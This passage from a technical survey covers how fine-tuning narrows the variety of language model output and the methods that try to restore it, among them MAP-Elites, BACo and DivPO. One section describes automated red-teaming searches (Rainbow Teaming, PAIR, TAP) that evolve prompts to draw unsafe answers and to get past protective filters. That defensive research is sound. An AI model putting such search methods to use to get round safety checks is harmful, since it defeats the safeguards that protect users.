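The case is weaker for stories. No model can write out the full range of possible stories, and a stated probability of 0.1 for one particular story can't be literally true, because any exact text of that length is extremely unlikely. Five stories in one reply may differ only because tuned models avoid repeating themselves within a list, as they did with West and Potts's random numbers. About a third of the base model's measured variety in poems did not return, though some of that variety may have come from bad poems.

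Removing the chat template tests more directly how much diversity survives fine-tuning. Chat software normally wraps each message in hidden markers that show who is speaking, and the model sees these markers throughout fine-tuning. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare instructions. The bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the average embedding distance between Llama 3's answers was 0.19 with the full template and 0.38 with bare instructions.

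The weights were identical in both conditions, so tuning cannot have erased the variety that returned. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with plain "user" and "assistant" labels, recovered only part of that variety. Some of the extra variety may be a partial return to base-model behaviour, including its failures. Dropping the template also puts some alignment gains at risk, since Yun and colleagues found that models follow checkable instructions and solve grade-school mathematics problems best when the format matches the one used in fine-tuning.

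### What supervised examples pass on

Typicality bias can't explain the loss of diversity in supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preferences. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the narrow range of the training examples. They compared base and instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled the stories by genre, location, main character's name and five other features.

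Story variety rose with model size in base models but fell with size in instruct models, as *NoveltyBench* had reported earlier. Asking for several stories at once raised variety but didn't close the gap. In models the team trained, variety fell as the fit to the fine-tuning data improved and as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. This makes sense if the examples are less varied than the pretraining text, because a larger model or dataset then leads to closer imitation of a narrow source. It would be odd if fine-tuning merely taught a skill. Olmo 3's Think model may be an example of imitating a narrow source, since its supervised answers came from only two teacher models.

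A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Springer and colleagues built training sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more topics wrote stories about a wider range of topics.

Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If $z$ is the subject matter, the probability of an answer is

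$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Fine-tuning should improve the writing, $Q$, but leave the choice of subject, $R$, as it was after pretraining. Annotation-anchored training tries to do this in three steps:

1. During pretraining, put short tags before each passage that give its topic, characters, location and so on. Another language model writes the tags.
2. During fine-tuning, tag the example answers in the same way, but compute the loss only on the answers, so that training does not push the model towards the examples' narrow choice of tags.
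3. When the finished model receives a prompt, let it generate tags first and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

The team pretrained small models from scratch and fine-tuned them on Tülu 3's supervised data. The table gives the entropy of the story labels.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
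| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

At the largest size, annotations closed about 85% of the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was practically unchanged, at 62.3% against 62.4%. The stories also balanced variety and judged quality better across a range of temperatures, although at this scale they are not always coherent. In one published sample, a woman introduced as Amira and a shadowy stranger are then named as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

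The main drawback is that developers have to start at pretraining. Applying only the later steps to an ordinary base model produced much less variety than the full method. The experiments also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the variety would survive DPO or reinforcement learning.

If models copy the range of their training examples, more varied examples should make their output more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and divided the model's value by the human value. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied, or over-dispersed.

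Before fine-tuning on human answers, three of four instruct models had median ratios of 1.6–2.9 on questions from three large opinion surveys. On programming problems, where the team scored the structural similarity of programs rather than exact matches, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so not all of them were too narrow. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. If $C(p)$ is the human collision probability and $C(q)$ the model's,

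$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If two people agree 25% of the time and the divergence is 0.01, two of the model's answers must agree between 15% and 35% of the time. This bound is useful for multiple-choice questions. For long texts, the divergence adds up over the tokens and can easily exceed 1, and the inequality then allows any rate of agreement.

In Springer and colleagues' experiments, more examples made models' outputs less varied, while here they often made them more varied. The results are compatible because in both cases the model moved towards the variety of its examples. Developers who want human variety would therefore need examples that reflect the answers of many different people, which a couple of teacher models can't supply. Collecting more preferences would not have the same effect, because if annotators favour familiar text, a larger sample of their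 choices only measures that taste more precisely.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Some repeated patterns are far more common in a model's output than in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using plain requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. That name was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary novels.

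Olmo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search them for the source of the words. The words were very rare in the pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 contained at least one of them. A model that reproduced that proportion would use the words in about 4% of its stories.

The baseline may explain part of the discrepancy. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction or adult material, presumably written for specific requests, and the lighthouse stories are more concentrated in generic fiction. Their share of replies to a bare "Write a story" could therefore be well above 4%. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

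They also found that the words became more common in later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that a preference for safe, familiar stories amplified a small part of the data. But for DPO they counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would not be expected to make the model favour them.

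Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and found that banning familiar names made other names repetitive instead, much as GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37. A more successful method, which cut repetition by 89% on average, had the model write each story with placeholders and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. The model still had no memory of the names it had used in earlier stories, so the team kept a running count outside the model and penalised names that came up too often. With the count, the chance that two characters from different points in a model's output shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

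## Quality-diversity search outside the model, and its use in red-teaming

Keeping a running count of character names outside the model is a small example of a more general approach. Developers can leave an assistant narrow and reliable, and get variety from a separate program that calls it many times, stores the results and prompts it for outputs not yet in the collection. Because the program can change the prompt, the collection may be varied even if each prompt produces much the same answer every time. Developers using this approach aim to make variety inside the model unnecessary, and the model itself remains as narrow as before.

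These programs perform quality-diversity search, which collects many good solutions that differ from one another. The technique is older than today's assistants and comes from evolutionary computation, where a program randomly changes candidate solutions and builds on the promising ones.

### Novelty search

A search usually treats an option as promising if it is closer to a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that this can lead the search into dead ends. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers further in, but a program that counted only progress towards freedom would reject that move.

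Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The user first chooses a descriptor, a short list of numbers that describes what a candidate does, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

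The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive that permanently keeps candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation. As a region fills up, new candidates there get lower novelty scores, so the search moves elsewhere.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze, using the robot's final position as the descriptor. The conventional search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, which led the search into nearby dead ends. Both methods solved the easier of two mazes in all 40 runs, but novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the conventional search. The conventional search solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for a search that chose parents at random.

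A search over text needs some measure of quality as well as novelty. A robot can finish in only so many places, which keeps the search for new ones manageable. Text has no such limit, so a language model rewarded only for novelty could produce new nonsense indefinitely. OPT-1.3B did much the same when Xiao and colleagues rewarded entropy without a reference model.

### One winner per cell

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, is the best-known method that combines the two. It works as follows:

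1. Choose a quality score and a few descriptors. For robot designs, quality might be speed, and the descriptors might be height and weight.
2. Divide each descriptor into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive.
3. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its candidate. This change is the mutation. The program may also combine two candidates.
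5. Measure the new candidate. If its cell is empty, store it there. If the cell has an occupant with a lower score, replace it. Otherwise discard the newcomer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

Candidates compete only with others in the same cell, so a fast, tall robot can't displace a slow, short one.

The same procedure can build a collection of short stories about a lost umbrella. Suppose the archive sorts stories by genre and ending, and a judge rates each one out of 10. The assistant's first three attempts are two romances with happy endings, rated 7 and 6, and a comedy with a happy ending, rated 5. The lower-rated romance drops out, which leaves two occupied cells, and five updates follow.

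| Update | Parent | New story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy comedy (5) | Mystery with an open ending, rated 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Happy romance (7) | Sad romance, rated 6 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Open-ended mystery (4) | Happy romance, rated 6 | Discarded, because the cell already has a 7 |
| 4 | Sad romance (6) | Mystery with an open ending, rated 8 | Replaces the 4 |
| 5 | Happy comedy (5) | The same comedy in smoother prose, rated 6 | Replaces the 5 |

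The archive now looks like this:

| | Happy ending | Open ending | Sad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 7 | empty | 6 |
| Mystery | empty | 8 | empty |
| Comedy | 6 | empty | empty |

Four of the nine cells have a story, so coverage is 44%. The QD score, which is the sum of the stories' scores, has risen from 12 to 27. In update 4, the best story so far came from a parent in a different cell. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that taking parents from other cells helps, because MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Update 5 is less encouraging because it raised the QD score without adding a new idea.

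Some cells may stay empty, either because nothing could fit them or because the search never finds anything that does. Mouret and Clune also say the method is unnecessary if the user can move directly from one cell to another. An engineer has to change a robot's blueprint and then see how heavy and fast the result is, but anyone can ask an assistant for a sad comedy about an umbrella. Anyone applying the method to language models therefore has to show that the search does better than one direct request per cell.

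### Language models as mutator and judge

Early quality-diversity searches needed descriptors that a program could measure, such as height, but no formula measures how sad a story is. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models for both mutation and measurement. To mutate texts, the program puts a few stored ones in a prompt and a model writes another of the same kind. To measure quality, a second model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story on the requested subject, and the program uses the probabilities of the two answers as the score. The program places a story between romance and horror in the same way.

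They tried this on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician. After 2,000 steps, the search had a higher QD score than every alternative, including repeated sampling from a fixed prompt and a search for quality alone. However, the model that guided the search also produced these scores, so the team had people judge a selection of the texts without knowing which method each came from. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the search scored 0.772 and the fixed prompt 0.767, but people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher for quality on average (4.1 against 3.9). The sample was small and the raters were members of the team and their colleagues, but their ratings provide almost no evidence that the search was better than repeated sampling from a fixed prompt.

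The judge's mistakes may explain part of the gap. Its ratings mostly agreed with people's, but the agreement weakened for texts it rated between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings the judge overrated. Any archive carries this risk because the program keeps the highest-rated text in each cell, so a text the judge overrates is likely to stay.

People also choose the descriptors, and the search doesn't reward variation in anything else. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A language model can suggest more descriptors, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

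A poetry experiment with GPT-4 comes closest to testing the search against direct requests. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five poetic forms and five tones, and GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10. Each method had 200 attempts. Unguided requests for poems reached a QD score of 76, rewriting the same starting poem each time reached 99, and the search reached 130. The search still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. The mutation prompt asked for a different form and tone, but GPT-4 apparently tended to produce certain kinds of poem in response.

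The team then named a random form and tone in each mutation prompt. This guided search did about as well as asking GPT-4 directly for a poem of a random form and tone, with no parent poem, although the search did better than direct prompting with an older version of the model. For poems, then, most of the variety came from the list of forms and tones that people had written. The poems from the guided search also echoed the starting poem's image of green fields like waves. Bradley and colleagues see this as useful inspiration, since it gives a user more control over the result. But a reader who wanted 25 different poems might feel that they all expressed the same idea in different forms.

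### Mixing a tuned model with its base model

A search can store only what its mutator writes, so a more varied mutator would help. The base model is an obvious candidate, but its answers are worse. In a pilot test with Llama-3-8B, the base model gave 8.1 distinct answers in 10 and the instruct model gave 2.6, but a reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.3 and the instruct model's at 7.6. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two models within a single answer. Its method, BACo, has no archive and could replace ordinary sampling in a search or in a chat.

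Before each word, BACo chooses whether the base model or the instruct model will write it. In the best version, the instruct model writes the word whenever its own most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the instruct model writes it unless the base model's most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, in which case many continuations are plausible and the base model writes the word.

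Suppose the threshold is 30% and the answer so far is "On a rainy Sunday you could". If the base model's most likely next word has a probability of 15%, the base model generates the next word, perhaps "bake". If it then gives "bread" a probability of 60%, the instruct model generates the next word. The base model therefore tends to generate the words that determine the idea, and the instruct model generates most of the rest. With a higher threshold, the base model generates more of the words.

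Wang and colleagues compared BACo with temperature changes, several prompting methods and other ways of combining models. They report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest of these. Four annotators also compared BACo with the instruct model alone, at settings where a reward model gave the two similar scores. They judged BACo's answers more varied for 79% of *NoveltyBench* prompts and 64% of prompts from real chats, and rated its quality higher on both sets.

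Choosing between the models at random scored 0.45 on the team's overall measure, nearly as high as the best version's 0.47. But its gains were mostly in wording, and it did worse on measures of meaning. Combining two instruct models scored only 0.01, which supports the idea that the extra variety comes from the base model.

The improvement was smaller with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. At equal quality, 15% of BACo's answer pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p sampling, so most pairs were still fairly alike. BACo also sometimes ended answers too early when the threshold favoured the base model. It needs access to the base model, which rules out most commercial assistants. Since the base model has no safety training, Wang and colleagues recommend combining BACo with content filters and advise against using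 it for safety-critical work.

### Evolving a population of tuned models

Developers can also search for varied models rather than varied answers. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, May 2026) starts with Mistral-7B-Instruct and evolves a population of 32 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. A reward model scores each adapter for helpfulness, a safety classifier scores it for harmlessness, and its accuracy on 100 TruthfulQA questions serves as its honesty score. Over 50 generations, the program adds random noise to promising adapters and sometimes blends two of them. An archive with 1,000 cells, defined by the three scores, preserves adapters that balance the three aims differently.

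The table compares EvoPref with DPO and with ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. All three had the same computing budget, and the figures are medians over 30 runs.

| Measure | DPO | ORPO | EvoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference coverage | 67.1% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Prompts with near-identical answer templates | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.0% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench, a preference test | 74.9% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
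| MT-Bench conversation score, out of 10 | 7.51 | 7.58 | 7.62 |
| Safe answers to 500 adversarial prompts | 89.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

Preference coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method reaches at least 60% accuracy. Coverage rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the alignment scores stayed level or improved slightly. Without the archive, coverage fell to 71.2%, barely above ORPO's. The safest adapter gave safe answers 93.8% of the time and had a RewardBench accuracy of 74.8%.

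The evidence that EvoPref adds variety without losing alignment comes from an uneven comparison. EvoPref produces more than 100 adapters, while DPO and ORPO each produce one model. A fairer test would pool several ORPO models trained with different data or settings. The safety gain is also uncertain, because EvoPref's adapters were selected by a classifier from the same family as the one that graded the final answers, and ORPO had no similar chance to adapt to the grader. The study included no human evaluation.

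Another weakness is that the archive's descriptors separate cautious adapters from more forthcoming ones but don't capture differences in content, such as whether a response is about a museum or a loaf of bread. Separating adapters by caution is useful if a developer wants to offer both kinds. However, about a third of the stored adapters favoured helpfulness and had lower harmlessness scores, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.67 across the archive. Anyone who serves users from the whole archive therefore gives some of them a less safe model.

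### Archives for red-teaming

Red-teaming is the deliberate testing of a model for failures before other people find them. Variety matters because automated searches with a single goal often return many versions of the same failure, and a developer learns little more from a hundred of these than from one. Direct requests are also less useful here than they were for poems. GPT-4 can write a limerick when asked, but nobody can get a well-trained model to fail just by naming the type of failure they want.

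*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to this task. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of request. The program picks a stored test prompt and a different target cell, favouring cells where earlier results were weak. A language model adapts the prompt to that cell, and the model being tested answers it. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the less safe answer stays in the cell.

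After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B produced unsafe answers, according to GPT-4. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. The program had selected these prompts for causing failures, so the rates show what a persistent search could find in models from 2023 and 2024 rather than how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

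Two simpler versions of the program help answer the question the poetry experiment raised. One wrote new prompts for each cell without using the archive, much like a direct request. The other improved each cell's prompt separately, without moving material between cells. The full method found more failures in Llama 2-chat than either. A prompt that exposes one weakness can evidently be developed into one that exposes another, so in this case the archive contributes more than a list of categories.

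The judge is a weak point here too, and Samvelyan and colleagues took several precautions. Their judge compares two answers instead of scoring them, because a search can push a score to its maximum, leaving nothing to improve. It votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped. Two other classifiers, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, then measure the results. On 100 examples, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while two people agreed with each other 83% of the time. Classifiers this accurate can support a figure such as 92% as a rough estimate, but they may well be wrong about a single cell.

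The program also rejects any new prompt that shares too much wording with its parent, to keep a narrow mutator from filling the archive with rewordings. This removes near-copies, but the ten rainy-Sunday answers would easily pass. The check also compares a prompt only with its parent, so prompts in distant cells could still share an idea. Because the program chooses each new prompt's cell in advance, it doesn't verify that the prompt belongs there. These gaps make a full archive weaker evidence of variety than it appears.

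Developers can pair the archive's prompts with safe answers and fine-tune the model on them. Samvelyan and colleagues report that this made models substantially more robust, both to attacks absent from the training data and to further rounds of Rainbow Teaming, without reducing general ability or helpfulness. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Samvelyan says that Meta's Llama 3 models were evaluated and improved with the method. Here a search for varied test prompts, not varied answers from the assistant, contributed to an alignment gain.

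### Comparing archives with other search methods

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared MAP-Elites with other automated methods on a finer grid, with 625 cells defined by two properties of how a request is framed. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it departed from safe behaviour, and a cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5. Every method had 15,000 queries per model. In the table, PAIR and TAP are established methods that use one language model to look for failures in another. Each entry gives the number of cells the method reached, then the number that were failures.

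| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 / 370 | 227 / 146 | 452 / 0 |
| PAIR | 384 / 291 | 395 / 73 | 366 / 0 |
| TAP | 261 / 255 | 160 / 68 | 188 / 0 |
| Random prompts | 33 / 30 | 5 / 3 | about 56 / 0 |

MAP-Elites found the most failure cells in both models that had any. PAIR reached almost as many cells on Llama-3-8B, and on GPT-OSS-20B it reached far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failures. The number of cells reached is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures found. The comparison also somewhat favours MAP-Elites, because its task was to fill this grid, while the other methods were designed to find strong individual attacks.

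The table gives no margins of error, and they may be large. In a smaller experiment on five other models, Munshi and colleagues ran the search three times per model. The number of failure cells averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 77 for Mistral Large 3, and 85 with a standard deviation of about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An archive can also show which failures remain after a change, which a single overall success rate cannot. The team put three protective filters in front of Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and repeated the search with each. Between 27% and 77% of the original failure cells were still failures, depending on the filter.

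### What a nearly full archive can guarantee

If a developer has searched 96% of the cells and repaired every failure there, it is tempting to conclude that any remaining problem must be small. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, a study from August 2026, prove that this does not follow. They begin by separating three things that people may mean by coverage:

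- the share of cells where the search tried at least one candidate;
- the share where it found a real failure;
- the share where, after repair, there is a proven upper limit on how bad any failure can be.

GPT-5-Mini's archive had high coverage in the first sense and none in the second. Only the third supports a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be that share, $\varepsilon$ the limit on severity in the repaired cells, and $U$ the greatest severity anywhere else, including any harm that the repair itself caused. Then

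$$\text{average severity}\le \rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U,\qquad \text{worst severity}\le\max(\varepsilon,\,U)$$

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, and a developer has limited it to 0.02 in 96 of 100 cells. If each of the other four contains the worst possible failure, the average is still only about 0.06, but the maximum is 1. Coverage therefore limits the average severity and the share of bad cells, but not the severity of the worst failure, which could be in a single unchecked cell.

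Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities. At each stage, they set the severity of every cell the search had covered to nearly zero.

| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Increasing coverage of the grid from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 99.8% coverage, the remaining 0.15 came entirely from one unsearched cell.

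Real archives are harder to certify than this simulation. Repairing one failure in a cell doesn't make the whole cell safe, because a different prompt with the same descriptors may still cause a failure. A search that finds no failures is evidence, but not proof, that none exist. To bound the worst case, a developer would need to know that every possible attack lies within some distance $r$ of a tested one, and that severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The worst severity would then be at most $\varepsilon+Lr$. For ordinary language, nobody knows how to establish either number convincingly. All of these limits apply only to failures that fit somewhere in the grid. If people leave out a descriptor, a full archive can still miss a whole class of failures.

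Shihab and Afrin also tested real models, though they targeted process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a mathematical solution, rather than chat assistants. They searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its grade. Training one grader on the failures the search found cut the rate of such edits from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the grader became better at ranking solutions. After examining the cause, they attributed the gain to training on failures in general, not to the diversity of the archive.

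## Preference training that rewards varied answers

Searching outside the model can produce varied answers, but someone who asks an ordinary assistant a single question still gets its usual reply. A more direct approach is to tune the model itself towards variety, then check whether it is still as helpful and safe as before. Standard preference data do not reward variety, because each comparison records only which of two answers is better. Researchers have changed which pairs they train on or how much each pair counts, and some have added a bonus for variety during reinforcement learning. MARA and the entropy constraints described earlier even out probability across texts, whereas these methods measure how unusual each answer is, so their results depend heavily on the measure used.

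### Choosing and weighting unusual winners

When developers build preference pairs from a model's own answers, they usually sample many answers, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only this choice. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model and score each one with a reward model.
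2. Put the answers with scores near the top of the range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting, $\rho$, fixes how much of the range each group covers.
3. Choose the most unusual answer in the top group and reject the most ordinary answer in the bottom group.
4. Train on this pair with the standard DPO loss.

Suppose the best answers to the rainy-Sunday question are four museum visits, which score 8 to 9, and a blanket fort, which scores 8. The worst are two suggestions to watch television, which score 2, and an incoherent line about boats, which scores 1. Standard DPO would train the model to prefer the best museum answer over the line about boats. With $\rho=20\%$, DivPO would train it to prefer the blanket fort over one of the television answers. A weakness of DivPO is that it rarely uses the strangest bad answers as the rejected example, so training does little to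 discourage them directly.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to identify unusual answers: low probability under the model, rare words, and assessment by another language model. Their first test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a single prompt that asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The table shows the share of distinct values among valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes, and the share of all 10,000 outputs that were valid. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers as it learns.

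| Model | Distinct values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 46% |
| DPO | 20% | 99% |
| DivPO, rare words | 45% | 99% |
| Online DPO | 9% | nearly 100% |
| Online DivPO, rare words | 54% | nearly 100% |

DivPO more than doubled the variety and also fixed the format. But the researchers trained and tested it on the same prompt, and the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. To stop quality from falling, they also added pairs in which the rejected answer was an invalid output.

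On a second task, Lanchantin and colleagues asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, but their reward score was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list.

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in the stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
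| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, $\rho=10\%$ | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, $\rho=30\%$ | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, $\rho=50\%$ | 921 | 0.153 |

DivPO gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO. However, every setting that improved on the original model's quality produced fewer distinct words, and all those that produced more distinct words had slightly lower quality.

Diversified DPO (DDPO) keeps all the pairs but changes their weights. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) multiply the standard DPO loss for each pair by a weight based on the chosen answer's average embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt. They rescale the distances so that the most typical answer to each prompt has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. If four stories had average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3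 and 0.6, a linear rescaling would give them weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The model would learn most from pairs in which the most unusual story was chosen and nothing from pairs in which the most typical one was chosen.

The stories came from a Reddit community where users write fiction in reply to each other's prompts, and Chung and colleagues used upvotes to measure quality. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B base models on the stories, then applied DPO or DDPO. The best DDPO model, based on Llama, wrote stories almost as varied in meaning as the human ones. A reward model trained on the upvotes scored its stories only slightly below those of the best commercial assistant in the comparison.

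Five members of the team also compared sets of four stories, reading summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They judged DDPO's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. Much of that advantage probably comes from the training data, since the plain DPO model was also more varied than the commercial assistants. Comparing DDPO with DPO isolates the effect of the weighting, and the gap there was smaller. Raters found DDPO's set more varied in 62% of cases and DPO's in 26%, but agreement between them was low (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also preferred DDPO on quality, by 50% to 34%, but that difference could be due to chance.

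One prompt was a line of dialogue, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about a new leader or manager with self-doubt. DDPO's were about a president who could not take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. DDPO's stories are more varied, but at least two seem to have little to do with the prompt.

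DDPO needs several answers per prompt. When Chung and colleagues limited the data to four answers per prompt, DDPO's quality fell below DPO's, probably because too many of the winning answers had zero weight. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced some of the extra variety. DDPO's answers were still more varied than DivPO's in these tests, though DivPO's usually scored slightly higher on quality. Neither study tested refusals of harmful requests, so their results don't show whether this kind of alignment gain survives.

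### A bonus for unexpected words

In RLHF with a separate reward model, developers can instead add to the reward while the model is writing. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a technique from reinforcement learning in games, where programs receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. After each token, a small network predicts how the reference model will represent the text so far, and the size of its error becomes the bonus. The network keeps learning, so the bonus shrinks for surprises that recur often. A token gets no bonus if it was the model's most probable choice.

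The team tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, drawing ten per post at temperature 1. The table compares how much variety standard RLHF removed from the supervised model with how much the bonus restored. The team measured variety of wording by the share of distinct word sequences, and variety of meaning with embeddings.

| Model | Lost variety of wording restored | Lost variety of meaning restored | Reward score, standard RLHF | Reward score with bonus |
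|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 37% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 8% | 6% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 8% | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 11% | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus did not lower the reward score, although that score comes from the same reward model that guided the training. It restored much more variety in wording than in meaning, as one would expect from a bonus for individual tokens, because an unexpected word often just rephrases the same point. The results were better for Gemma 2B on general instructions, where the bonus restored about 40% of the lost variety in meaning. Sun and colleagues also report higher scores than standard RLHF on the MT-Bench conversation test.

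### Bringing back answers from the base model

If an instruct model recommends the museum 31 times out of 32, a training method that only selects among its answers has very little to work with. The base model may still suggest the blanket fort, but often in a rambling or broken answer. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, use the base model for ideas and the instruct model to write them up. Their method, REDIPO, has six steps:

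1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruct model. The team used about 5,500 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions.
2. Ask the instruct model to rewrite each base-model answer in its own style while keeping the subject, facts and point of view.
3. Remove answers that a judge model considers unsafe, and answers whose reward score is below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt. Drop the whole prompt if fewer than ten answers remain, or fewer than two from the base model.
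4. Give each remaining answer a marginal diversity score, which is one minus its similarity to the most similar other answer: $D(y_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)$.
5. Pair answers whose reward scores are no more than $\varepsilon=6$ points apart, and make the one with higher marginal diversity the chosen answer. Keep the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity, with a limit on how often any answer can appear.
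6. Train the instruct model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

The fifth step is the main difference from DivPO, where the chosen and rejected answers in every pair differ in both quality and variety. REDIPO pairs answers of roughly equal quality, so they differ mainly in variety.

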